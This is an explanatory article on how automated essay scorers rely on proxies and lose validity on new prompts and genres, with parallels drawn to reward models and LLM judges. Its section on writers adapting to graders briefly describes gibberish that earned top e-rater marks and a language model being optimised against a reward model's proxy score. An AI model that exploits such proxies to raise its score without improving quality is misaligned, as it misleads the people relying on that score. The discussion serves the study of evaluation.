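# How Essay Scorers Fail on New Genres, and What This Teaches About Reward Models

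## How does a learned grader work, and when is its score valid?

A learned grader is a computer model that scores text by imitating human judgements. The oldest kind is the automated essay scorer, which predicts the score a trained human rater would give a student's essay. The other two kinds mostly grade text that machines write. A reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, and AI developers use its scores to train a language model or to select among that model's outputs. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) instructed in ordinary language to score or compare texts.

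People build and check a grader on one collection of texts and then use it on another. Since the 1960s, essay-scoring researchers have collected cases where this works well and cases where it goes badly wrong. Whether their findings apply to reward models and LLM judges depends partly on how similarly the three kinds of grader work.

### Page's two words

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In a 1966 article, quoted in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), Page coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human reader, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that one hopes will approximate the trin. Computers of the time couldn't tell whether a word suited its sentence, but they could count the words in an essay that weren't on a list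 of common words, and a student with good diction will probably use more of those. Most people now call the quality that a score should measure the "construct", and the measurable stand-in the "proxy".

A proxy can be present without the quality it is meant to indicate. Perelman, a critic of machine scoring, compares one to a private library. Someone who lives among three walls of books is probably well read, but anyone can buy books, and interior decorators buy them by the foot.

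*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the first trial in full. At least four teachers independently rated each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured thirty proxes in each essay. Here are some of the proxes, with their correlations with the teachers' ratings (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a minus sign means that essays with more of the measured feature tended to get lower ratings).

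| Prox | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Spread of word lengths | .53 |
| Average word length | .51 |
| Number of commas | .34 |
| Essay length in words | .32 |
| Title present | .04 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 |
| Number of apostrophes | −.23 |
| Words on a list of common words | −.48 |

Commas and apostrophes do not themselves make writing good or bad, though the apostrophes presumably come from contractions, and so from an informal style. But the best weighted combination of all thirty features correlated .71 with the human ratings. Page then fitted the weights on half of the essays and applied them to the other half, written by different students. A table headed "Which One is the Computer?" gives the correlations among five judges, four human and one machine, labeled A to E. The correlations range from .44 to .61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical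 purposes. The machine reached this level of agreement while largely ignoring word order, which Page granted was "of crucial and unceasing importance" to a human reader.

Page's paper separates "rating simulation", which reproduces the human score by whatever means work, from "master analysis", which would measure the trins themselves. It classes the thirty proxes as rating simulation.

### How e-rater gets from an essay to a number

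Most of the large essay scorers that followed were commercial products with dozens or hundreds of undisclosed features. E-rater is an exception. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used it since 1999, and *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes its second version almost step by step.

The program first extracts ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style. To find grammatical errors, the program searches for pairs of neighbouring words, or of parts of speech, that are unusually rare in edited prose. For each category, it adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm, which makes the distribution less lopsided. Two more features measure how rare the words are and how many letters they have on average.

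The organisation feature relies on a separate program, trained on essays that people annotated by hand, to label each stretch of text as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. E-rater then measures how far the essay falls short of a template of an introductory paragraph, three body paragraphs that each pair a main point with support, and a concluding paragraph. A fourth main point does not raise this feature's value. The development feature is the average length of the labelled stretches. The last two features concern content and compare the essay's words with those of already-scored essays on the same writing prompt (the question or assignment that an essay answers), one score level at a time.

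ETS sets the weights by regression, using at least a few hundred essays that human raters have scored. It first puts every feature on a common scale by subtracting the feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The regression then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the features closest to the human scores. Experts can also set the weights by judgement. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) reports the average weights for the GRE "issue" task, in which test takers argue for a position: organisation 30%, development 28%, the two content features 11% together, usage 9%, mechanics 8%, word length 5%, grammar and vocabulary 4% each, and style 1%.

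To score a new essay, the program computes its features, standardises them using the means and standard deviations from the training essays, and takes their weighted average. It then rescales the result so that machine scores have the same mean and spread as a single human rater's scores. Without rescaling, the machine scores would bunch in the middle, as regression predictions do. With the GRE weights, being one standard deviation above average in organisation raises an essay's score as much as being seven and a half standard deviations above average in grammar.

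The two most heavily weighted features are organisation and development. In the 2010 description, organisation depends on the number of labelled stretches in an essay, and development depends on the number of words in each. Multiplying these two quantities gives roughly the essay's word count, even though Attali and Burstein took "great care" to keep the features relatively independent of essay length.

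Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, objected that scorers of this type usually lack a detailed theory of why their features amount to good writing, and that a regression picks whatever weights best predict the scores of one particular group of readers. E-rater's small, readable feature set was partly a response to this kind of complaint, and it at least lets outsiders see the weights.

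### Scorers without a feature list

Neural networks removed the need for hand-made features, as Li and Ng describe in their survey *Automated Essay Scoring* (2024). A neural scorer converts the essay into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the network's internal weights until the vector predicts the human score. An influential design from 2016 used one network to pick up patterns in short runs of words and another to combine them across the whole essay. Most later systems fine-tune a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has already learned a good deal about English by predicting missing words in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on scored essays. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) reports that the early neural systems agreed with human raters more closely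 than feature-based models did, especially on longer and more complex essays.

But a fine-tuned scorer still fits the scores that particular raters gave to particular essays, and it can use any pattern in the text that helps predict them. It still relies on proxies, but they are no longer named features. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, an ETS study, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) rank scoring methods by how much of the scoring process a person can inspect. Features that experts built to match the scoring criteria rank first, followed by general linguistic features, a language model's internal vectors, and direct requests to an LLM for a score. The researchers warn that thousands of parameters increase the risk that a score depends on something irrelevant to writing.

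### How a reward model learns from pairs

Essay raters give each essay a number, but the people who supply data for a reward model usually read two answers to the same request and say which is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that people often compare answers more reliably than they score them.

To turn choices into scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives it as follows. Suppose each answer has a hidden positive strength, p, and that a person prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. Divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and what remains is

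P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability is .5 if the two scores are equal, about .73 if A is one point ahead, and about .88 if A is two points ahead.

The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, r. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the formula gives the probability that a person would pick the answer the annotator picked. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical case, a 72-billion-parameter model trained for only one pass through its preference pairs because longer training didn't help. The paper calls the resulting score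 a "proxy metric" for quality, which is close to Page's term.

E-rater and reward models closely resemble each other. E-rater is a linear regression on human scores that uses ten explicit features. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "logistic regression on reward differences", where the features are ones the network has learned.

An essay score of 4 refers to a level that somebody has written down, but a reward of 4 has no such definition, and this difference matters a good deal for new genres. The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same request, the constant could differ for every request and the model would fit its data equally well. A reward of 4 for a poem and a reward of 4 for a legal summary have no agreed relation, because no annotator compared the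 two.

### What an LLM judge does instead

An LLM judge doesn't have to be fitted to human scores. A user gives it instructions and the text, and it returns a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat assistants. Under these instructions, the model must act as an impartial judge of two answers, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, disregard the answers' order and length, and finish with a verdict for one of them or a tie. For essays, Li and Ng show a similar prompt, in which GPT-3.5 receives the rubric of an English exam (the written criteria and score levels that a rater applies) and must return a score from 0 to 9 with no explanation.

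Casabianca and colleagues point out that a prompted model's score has no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone fine-tunes the model on them. The score depends instead on what the model learned about good and bad writing from its general training. The model also generates the score as text, so the score can change with the wording of the instructions and with technical settings. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this sensitivity as a weakness of the usual approach. Li and Ng found that prompted models, with and without a few scored examples, scored essays considerably worse than trained scorers did. They suspected that the models interpret rubrics differently from people. *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (2025) describes the same tendency across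 several other studies. All of these comparisons used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the gap may be smaller now.

The distinction between judges and reward models has also become less clear. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes "generative" reward models, which learn from human preferences but write a critique of an answer before scoring it, as a judge might.

### Measuring agreement

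To check an essay scorer, researchers compare its scores with a human rater's on essays they kept out of training. The standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. As Li and Ng define it, for a scale with N possible scores,

QWK = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) × O(i,j)] / [Σ w(i,j) × E(i,j)], with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O(i,j) is the number of essays that the human scored i and the machine scored j. E(i,j) is the number expected if the human and the machine each kept their own totals for each score but their scores were unrelated. The weight w increases with the size of the disagreement. On a six-point scale, it is 1/25 for a one-point difference and 9/25 for a three-point difference. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

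Suppose that a human rater gives 70% of essays a 4 and a program gives every essay a 4. The program matches the rater 70% of the time, but its QWK is exactly 0 because QWK corrects for chance agreement. QWK also falls when a program scores every essay one point higher than the rater does, even though the two sets of scores still correlate perfectly. For comparison, Attali and colleagues found that two human raters of GRE issue essays reached a QWK of .74 with each other.

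Reward models have no fixed scale, so QWK doesn't suit them. Researchers usually test them on new pairs of answers and measure how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a person preferred.

### Validity, and two ways to lose it

A machine's scores can closely match a human rater's without being valid. Attali and Burstein, who had an interest in good agreement figures, wrote that a program that considers only an essay's length is clearly "not valid," even though it can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other.

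Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score, so no program is valid in itself. An e-rater score might be good evidence that an applicant can write an orderly argument in half an hour, but poor evidence that they can write a novel or a good letter of condolence. Similarly, a reward model's score might be good enough for picking the better of two ordinary answers but still be a bad target to maximise.

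Two things threaten validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means the score leaves out part of what it should measure. Page's proxes left out word order, and e-rater has no feature for whether a claim is true. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, which means scores differ because of something other than the construct. If two students reason equally well but one pads, the resulting difference in their scores is construct-irrelevant. So is any difference caused by rater severity, a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than others do. The length-only program has both problems, because it ignores nearly everything about writing and gives full credit for padding.

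Several kinds of evidence could support a score. Casabianca and colleagues list documented links between the features and the rubric, correlations with other tests of the same ability, expert review of unusual responses, comparisons across groups of test takers, and studies of how the scores affect people. For a prompted LLM, they also ask for a written reason for choosing that model, a record of the instructions, and proof that the scores stay stable when the model is run again. Attali and Burstein favoured a check that earlier researchers had neglected: whether the machine's score on one essay predicts how the same student does on a different one.

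### Five things that can change

All of that evidence comes from particular texts, written by particular people for a particular purpose. When a grader scores texts that differ from the ones it was trained or checked on, statisticians call this a distribution shift. The term covers several situations, and scoring goes wrong for different reasons in each.

The mildest change is usually a new topic, where the question is different but the students, the rubric and the type of essay stay the same. E-rater's error counts should still work fairly well, since a misspelling is an error on any topic. Its two content features can't, because they depend on already-scored essays about the same question.

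A new genre causes a deeper problem, because it can change how a feature relates to quality. A genre is a kind of text with its own purpose and audience, such as a persuasive letter or a story. If a class writes about whether the town should close its main street to cars, the 450-word answers will tend to be better than the 150-word ones, because an extra reason, an example or a reply to an objection takes up room. A regression on those essays will correctly give length a positive weight. If the same class then writes poems about the street, a pupil who cuts forty lines to twelve has probably done more work, and written a better poem, than one who keeps all forty. The scorer will still add points for every extra line, not because it has a bug, but because it applies a weight that was right for the essays it was trained on.

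The organisation feature would work no better on a poem. Attali and Burstein designed it for persuasive and informative essays, and a poem has no thesis or three main points for it to detect. Developers have known about such limits since at least 1999, when the makers of another essay scorer said in a Christian Science Monitor story, *Essays get the electronic red pen*, that their program could not grade creative writing.

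A grader's scores can become less valid when the writers change, even if the task stays the same. People who learned English after different first languages make different errors, and a program may detect some of those errors more easily than others. Casabianca and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning an LLM on essays by native speakers of Spanish and then using it to score everyone else's.

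A change in grading criteria can make a scorer's predictions wrong even if the essays stay the same. If a school that used to grade overall quality decides to grade the use of evidence, the correct scores change, but a scorer with fitted weights will keep predicting the old ones until someone collects new ratings and refits it. A reward model has the same problem if its annotators preferred thorough answers and its users want brief ones. An LLM judge has an advantage, at least in principle, because one can rewrite its instructions.

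Last, writers may adapt to the grader. The score itself causes this change, whereas the other four come from outside. Page's pupils did not know that a machine would count their commas, so the count reflected how they normally wrote. Once writers know which features raise the score, they can produce those features without writing well. Perelman and three students showed this by building a program whose gibberish earned top marks from e-rater. A student taking an exam gets a few attempts at this, but a language model trained against a reward model gets a score for each answer it produces. After every batch, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, often for thousands of batches.

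## How far do human writing scores carry over from one genre to another?

If human scores mean one thing for letters and another for stories, a learned grader that imitates those scores perfectly will be inconsistent in the same way.

Human scores might fail to carry over between genres for two reasons. The first is that a writer's skill may vary by genre. A pupil who tells a good story may write a poor letter of complaint, so both scores can be right even though neither predicts the other. This limits what anyone can conclude about a pupil, or a language model, from good work in one genre. The second is that raters may be inconsistent across genres. They might agree about stories but not about letters, or hold letters to a tougher standard. This is the more direct problem for a learned grader, because it puts errors into the scores the grader learns from.

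### Splitting up the differences between scores

An ordinary reliability figure combines every kind of error into one number. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates the different kinds. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains it with an invented study in which a group of people answer several writing prompts and every rater scores every answer.

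Smith can then divide the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts. One part comes from persons, because some people write better on average across all prompts and raters. Other parts come from prompts, since some are harder, and from raters, since some are more severe. The rest involve interactions. A person-by-prompt interaction occurs when Ann beats Ben on one prompt but loses to him on another. A person-by-rater interaction occurs when one rater prefers Ann's work and another prefers Ben's. The last part combines the three-way interaction between person, prompt and rater with the variance Smith can't explain.

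The generalizability coefficient is the share of the differences between people's average scores that reflects lasting differences between the people:

coefficient = V(person) / [V(person) + V(error)]

V stands for variance. The error includes only the interactions with persons, each divided by the number of prompts, raters or both that Smith averages over. A hard prompt does not count as error here because it lowers everyone's score without changing their order. When the level of a score matters, as with a pass mark, the error also includes the differences between prompts and between raters. The resulting coefficient, called the index of dependability, is usually lower.

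In Brennan's example, the variance is .25 for persons, .15 for person-by-prompt, .04 for person-by-rater and .12 for the unexplained part. With three prompts and two raters, the error variance is .15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6, or about .09, and the coefficient is .25/(.25 + .09), or about .74.

Brennan then describes a second investigator, Sam Jones, who would use the same three prompts every time. Jones counts being good at those particular prompts as part of the skill, so the person-by-prompt variance moves from the error to the numerator, and the coefficient rises to .88. The essays and scores are the same, but Jones can no longer draw conclusions about other prompts. The same limit applies when developers check an essay scorer on new essays about old prompts.

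### Twelve texts from each pupil

Earlier studies had usually set either several topics in one genre or a single topic in each of several genres, which made it impossible to separate the effects of genre and topic. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, set three topics in each of four genres. Sixty-seven Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12 wrote persuasive letters to companies, argumentative essays to prepare for a class discussion, adventure stories for a school newspaper, and stories about their own experiences. The three letters were about a supermarket's toys, a petrol station's musical tickets and a chocolate company's CD.

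Raters read typed copies so that handwriting couldn't sway them, and the copies kept every mistake. A jury of three student teachers, from a pool of 32, compared each text with an average example for the same task. The example counted as 100, so a text twice as good got 200 and a text half as good got 50. Across the twelve tasks, reliability, where 1 would mean no rating error, ranged from .49 to .68 for a single rater and from .73 to .86 for a whole jury, so people could evidently tell better texts from worse ones within a task.

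The scores contained much less information about who could write. Here is how the variance divides for a single text and a single rater.

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Pupil | 10% |
| Genre | 11% |
| Pupil by genre | 4% |
| Topic within a genre | 2% |
| Pupil by topic within a genre | 19% |
| Rater within a topic | 18% |
| Pupil by rater, and unexplained | 36% |

Only the 10% in the top row reflects a pupil's general writing skill. The 11% for genre means average scores were higher in some genres than in others, but that figure is hard to interpret because each task had its own example text, whose score was set at 100 even if it was better or worse than the examples for other tasks. A genre could therefore look difficult just because its examples were good.

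A pupil's place in the class changed a great deal with the topic, even within one genre. This interaction between pupil and topic accounted for 19% of the variance in scores, and changing the genre as well added only 4%. These components imply a low expected correlation between two texts by the same pupils when one rater scores each text. It is about .20 if the texts belong to the same genre and not much lower, .14, if they don't.

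### What more texts and more raters achieve

Putting the Dutch figures into the formula shows how best to spend a fixed amount of effort. With G genres, T texts in each genre and R raters for each text,

coefficient = 10.0 / [10.0 + 4.0/G + 19.1/(G × T) + 35.7/(G × T × R)]

| Genres | Texts per genre | Raters per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .14 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | .22 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | .31 |
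| 3 | 1 | 1 | .34 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | .58 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | .71 |

Reading one text three times takes about as much rating time as reading three texts once each, but it helps less, because extra raters don't reduce the error that comes from which topic the writer happened to get. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise the coefficient for one text only to .30. The same limit would apply to an essay scorer that perfectly reproduced the average opinion of a thousand teachers.

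Staying in one genre also limits the coefficient to .71, however many letters a pupil writes, because the 4.0 does not shrink while G is 1. Twelve texts spread over four genres already reach .71, and Bouwer and colleagues recommend that design as the minimum for ranking pupils. They calculate that judging pupils against a fixed standard would take four texts in each of six genres, with three raters for every text, which few schools are going to do.

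### How uneven are writers?

An older American study found that students wrote much more consistently across genres. *Generalizability Studies* (Lane, 2001) analysed Pennsylvania's grade 11 writing assessment, which covered narrative, informational and persuasive writing. For each pair of genres, three raters scored four essays from each of nearly 300 students, two per genre. Differences between students accounted for 57% to 64% of the variance in scores, about six times the Dutch share. The interaction between student and genre accounted for 0% to 2%.

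Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The Pennsylvania students were about five years older, and the same three raters read every text within a pair of genres, whereas the Dutch study divided its texts among 32 student teachers, who used an open-ended scale. We can't tell from either study which of these differences mattered. But in Pennsylvania, as in the Dutch study, the order of the students changed much more between prompts in the same genre (15% to 18% of the variance) than between genres.

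In *Assessing the Writing Achievement of Young Struggling Writers*, Graham, Hebert and colleagues (2016) studied 137 second- and third-graders in Washington, D.C., whose teachers had picked them out as struggling and who had scored in the bottom quarter on a story-writing test. Each child wrote a story, a personal narrative, an opinion essay and an informative text. The quality scores for any two genres correlated between .44 and .60. Lasting differences between children made up 46% of the variance in quality, and the interaction between child and task made up 54%. A reliability of .80 would take five texts per child. A reliability of .90, which the researchers consider necessary for decisions about individual children, would take eleven.

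Graham and colleagues conclude that performance in one genre only weakly predicts performance in others. The correlations support that, but each child wrote only one text per genre, so the topic always changed along with the genre. The Dutch and Pennsylvania results suggest that a child's score on a second story might not have predicted the score on the first much better than the opinion essay score did.

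Their data also suggest that length is a risky proxy for quality across genres. The children wrote fewer words in opinion essays than in informative texts, yet the third-graders' opinion essays got higher quality scores. Raters used separate example papers for each genre, so the quality scores are only loosely comparable. Still, a scorer that gave length the same weight in both genres would have pushed the third-graders' scores in the wrong direction.

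Other studies confirm that the task matters a lot, but they don't isolate genre. Schoonen (2005), in *Generalizability of writing scores*, had five raters score four essays by each of 89 pupils, in grade 6 like the Dutch pupils of 2015. Overall, tasks contributed more variance than raters did. But the amounts depended heavily on whether raters gave one overall score or separate ones, and on whether they scored content and organisation or language use, so no single figure describes how well writing scores generalise. *Generalizability of Student Writing across Multiple Tasks*, which looked at more natural assignments, attributes 77% of the error variance to differences between the same person's assignments.

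Adults' scores are not much more consistent from one piece of writing to another. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022) examined papers that students had written for their courses. Two readers' scores for the same paper correlated .70, but the average score over two papers by the same student had a reliability of only .54. Scores on the GRE's timed essays correlated .35 with the scores for course writing. That correlation is low, but the unreliability of the course-writing scores would lower it even if both kinds of writing drew on exactly the same skill.

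There is therefore strong evidence that writers perform unevenly, but rather weak evidence that genre itself is the cause. I would not extend these findings to distant genres, or build a grader on the assumption that they extend, because every genre in these studies is ordinary prose that schools teach.

 None of the researchers compared essays with poems or legal summaries.

### How uneven are raters?

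Raters disagree widely when they are given no criteria. *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) describes a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people from different professions to grade 300 texts without criteria. The average correlation between raters ranged from .22 among business executives to .41 among English teachers, and every text received at least five different grades. Diederich's group sorted the raters into five types, according to whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

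It is harder to establish whether raters disagree more about some genres than others, partly because they can disagree about how high to mark or about which texts are better. In the 2015 Dutch study, differences in how severely raters marked accounted for 14% of the variance in personal stories and 24% in persuasive letters and argumentative essays. Bouwer and colleagues suggest that raters knew best what a good personal story looks like. But single raters ranked personal stories less reliably (.49 to .61) than persuasive letters (.62 to .65), so familiarity with the genre can't easily explain both results.

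Teaching experience made little difference. Teachers with at least five years in the upper primary grades also scored the persuasive letters. Their severity varied somewhat less than the student teachers' (18% against 24%), but their scores were hardly any better at predicting which pupils could write persuasive letters in general.

The struggling writers' texts give clearer evidence that genre affects the reliability of scores. Pairs of raters had a reliability of .87 or more on stories, personal narratives and opinion essays, but only .79 on the second-graders' informative texts and .72 on the third-graders'. A grader trained on all four genres would therefore learn from noisier scores for the informative texts. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Lane found that raters were about equally severe in every genre, although scores for persuasive writing were slightly less dependable.

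These figures don't show whether raters apply different criteria to different genres. They probably do, since a story needs things that a letter of complaint doesn't. But shifting criteria can make writers look more uneven than they are. Suppose raters reward vivid detail in one task and clear structure in the next. Two pupils whose strengths differ but stay the same will then swap ranks, which the analysis will count as a pupil-by-topic interaction. Bouwer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 19%, because each topic had its own example text, though they think it unlikely given how well the juries agreed.

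### Training raters and giving them examples

Large testing programmes train raters for the genre they will score rather than relying on them to carry over a standard from another. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes how 1,329 raters prepared to score short answers in an American assessment. For the writing questions, they learned a rubric specific to the purpose of the writing (opinion, narrative or informative) and the pupils' grade band. They then studied anchor responses, which are real answers that illustrate each score, and practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the expert score on at least seven of ten answers, with no score more than one point off. During live scoring, one in twenty answers had already been scored by experts and served as a hidden check on the raters.

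Differences between teams, questions and raters together accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in accuracy, and the study's author thinks the training and monitoring probably kept these differences small. Raters' performance on the qualifying sets predicted their later accuracy, but their experience and education did not. The answers were short and the scale ran only from 0 to 2, so essay scoring might well be harder to control. Accuracy here means agreement with the programme's experts, who could also be wrong about a genre.

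Research by Sara Weigle, cited in *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, found that training makes raters more consistent with themselves but doesn't make them all score alike. Scoring guides can also help. In *Effects of using a scoring guide on essay scores* (2007), ten Turkish teachers varied less in their scores when they had a guide, though the study included only 21 students.

Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh gave raters five benchmark letters, worth 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, with notes explaining each score. Raters placed each new text on this scale by comparing it with the benchmarks. In the first of two experiments, 36 untrained undergraduates scored persuasive letters using either the benchmarks, a general impression or a 15-item checklist. Differences in rater severity accounted for 35% of the variance in scores based on general impressions, but only 8% with either benchmarks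 or the checklist. The share of variance due to differences between pupils rose from 23% with general impressions to 33% with benchmarks.

The gain came from bringing raters to a common level of severity. Benchmarks did not make them agree better about which letters were best. Excluding effects that raise or lower all pupils' scores alike, differences between pupils account for 39% of the variance with general impressions and 38% with benchmarks. The reliability of a single rater didn't differ significantly between the methods either. Statisticians can also correct for severity afterwards, for instance with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how harsh each rater is. Preference data for reward models largely avoid the problem of severity, because the same annotator reads both answers and is presumably as harsh on one as on the other, but annotators still disagree about which answer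 is better.

The second experiment tested whether a benchmark scale still works when the task changes. Ten undergraduates scored 120 texts after fifteen minutes of training. Half the students used benchmark letters about chocolate bars, and the other half used benchmark letters about collecting Smurfs. They all scored letters on the same topic as their benchmarks first, then persuasive letters on the other topic, and finally letters advising another child on how to get good marks for writing.

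| Texts scored | Reliability of five raters, chocolate scale | Reliability of five raters, Smurf scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic and genre | .92 | .91 |
| New topic, same genre | .90 | .92 |
| New topic and genre | .87 | .84 |

A new topic made no significant difference. The new genre lowered reliability on both scales, though only the fall on the Smurf scale was statistically significant. The reliability of five raters' average score on that scale fell from .92 to .84. For a single rater, the standard conversion formula gives a larger fall, from about .70 to .51. The raters also found the advice letters much harder to score. But they always scored those last, so tiredness may have contributed. There were also only five raters per scale.

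Persuasive letters and letters of advice are similar genres, and the experiment measured only whether raters agreed, not whether their scores were right. The benchmarks in the first experiment were based on criteria that included a clear statement of the problem and a question to the reader, but a letter of advice may need neither. If five raters all marked one down for lacking them, their reliability would be excellent, and a model trained on their scores would learn the same mistake.

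## How well does an essay scorer do on prompts and genres it was not trained on?

A school that sets a new essay question would like to reuse its existing scorer, because collecting hundreds of human scores for every question is slow and expensive. Researchers call this cross-prompt scoring. They usually test it by taking scored essays on several prompts, training the scorer on all but one prompt, and comparing its scores for the essays on the held-out prompt with the human scores. They repeat this for every prompt and average the results.

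Scoring new essays on prompts the scorer was trained on is much easier than scoring essays on new prompts, though the two tests can look alike in a results table. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) criticises an earlier study that reported a QWK of .81 after training and testing on essays from the same eight prompts. The 2026 paper's own scorer stayed stable on eight unseen argumentative prompts.

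### What the main datasets contain

Most published results come from ASAP, a set of 12,978 essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize competition. The table below takes genres, lengths and score ranges from *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) and grade levels from *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024).

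| Prompt | Genre | Grade | Average words | Score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effects of computers on people | Persuasive | 8 | 420 | 2–12 |
| 2. Banning media from libraries | Persuasive | 10 | 430 | 1–6 |
| 3. How a cyclist's surroundings affect him | Source-based | 10 | 127 | 0–3 |
| 4. Why a text ends as it does | Source-based | 10 | 109 | 0–3 |
| 5. The mood of a memoir | Source-based | 8 | 147 | 0–4 |
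| 6. Obstacles in building the Empire State Building | Source-based | 10 | 180 | 0–4 |
| 7. Patience | Narrative | 7 | 205 | 0–30 |
| 8. A true story involving laughter | Narrative | 10 | 710 | 0–60 |

For the source-based prompts, pupils read a text and then answered a question about it.

PERSUADE is newer, larger and more uniform. It has about 26,000 argumentative essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, on 15 prompts about topics such as car-free cities and phones at school. Seven of the prompts come with a source text. Every essay has a score from 1 to 6, and the rubrics for the two kinds of prompt are nearly the same, except that the source-based one also requires evidence from the reading.

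If a scorer trained on the first seven ASAP prompts does badly on the eighth, the cause could be the new topic, answers far longer than any in the training set, or the 61-point scale the human raters used. Results measured by quadratic weighted kappa also aren't quite comparable between prompts. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that the metric can mislead depending on the score range, the number of essays and how unevenly the scores are spread.

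The standard test also never removes a whole genre. When researchers hold out the laughter prompt, the patience prompt normally stays in the training set, along with six prompts that aren't narrative. Li and Ng (2024), in *ICLE++*, call this "a rather strange setup", because a good story and a good persuasive essay need different things and raters score them with different rubrics. A good average on ASAP is therefore some evidence that a scorer can handle new prompts, but not that it could handle stories after training only on arguments.

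### When only the topic changes

ETS can run a much cleaner test than most researchers, because its exams use many prompts of the same type. Attali and colleagues studied three tasks. In the GRE issue task, test takers give their own opinion, and in the GRE argument task they criticise someone else's argument. The TOEFL independent task also asks for an opinion, but the writers' first language isn't English.

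For each prompt, the researchers trained a generic version of e-rater on essays from all the other prompts in the same task, using the eight features that don't depend on a prompt's vocabulary. They compared it with two versions trained on the prompt's own essays, one with the same eight features and one that also used e-rater's two content features. They measured each version's agreement with a human rater in QWK.

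| Task | Number of prompts | Second human rater | Generic | Own prompt, no content features | Own prompt, with content features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE issue | 113 | .74 | .76 | .76 | .77 |
| GRE argument | 139 | .78 | .72 | .73 | .76 |
| TOEFL independent | 26 | .70 | .72 | .73 | .73 |

With the same eight features, training on other prompts lowered agreement with human raters by .01 at most. On the two opinion tasks, the generic version agreed with a human rater slightly better than a second human rater did. The argument task was harder, presumably because raters look for particular flaws in the argument that test takers read. E-rater's content features made up 20% of the scoring weight on that task, compared with 11% on the issue task and 6% on TOEFL.

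The generic version matched the average human score slightly less closely than the version trained on the prompt did. For a typical prompt, its average differed from the human average by .05 to .10 standard deviations, compared with .01 to .03 for the prompt-trained version. But raters can be harsher on some prompts than on others, so the human average isn't necessarily right. To check this, Attali and colleagues compared essay scores with test takers' scores on other parts of the exam, which ETS statistically adjusts to mean the same thing on every test date. If raters were unusually harsh on one prompt, people with equal verbal scores would get lower essay scores on it. By this check, the human scores were no more consistent across prompts than the generic ones.

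So a new topic does little harm under these conditions, which were very favourable. The task, rubric, scale and kind of test taker all stayed the same. The generic scorer for each issue prompt was also trained on some 56,000 essays from 112 other prompts, which hardly anyone outside ETS could match. And because the scorer doesn't measure what an essay says, a new subject alone can't affect its scores much. Organisation and development have most of the weight, so long, orderly essays will score well on any subject.

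### Scoring with features that don't depend on the prompt

ASAP has only eight prompts, and they differ in nearly everything. One approach is to choose features that should mean roughly the same thing on every prompt. In *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring*, Li and Ng (2024) examined whether such features could match the complicated neural networks that had become standard.

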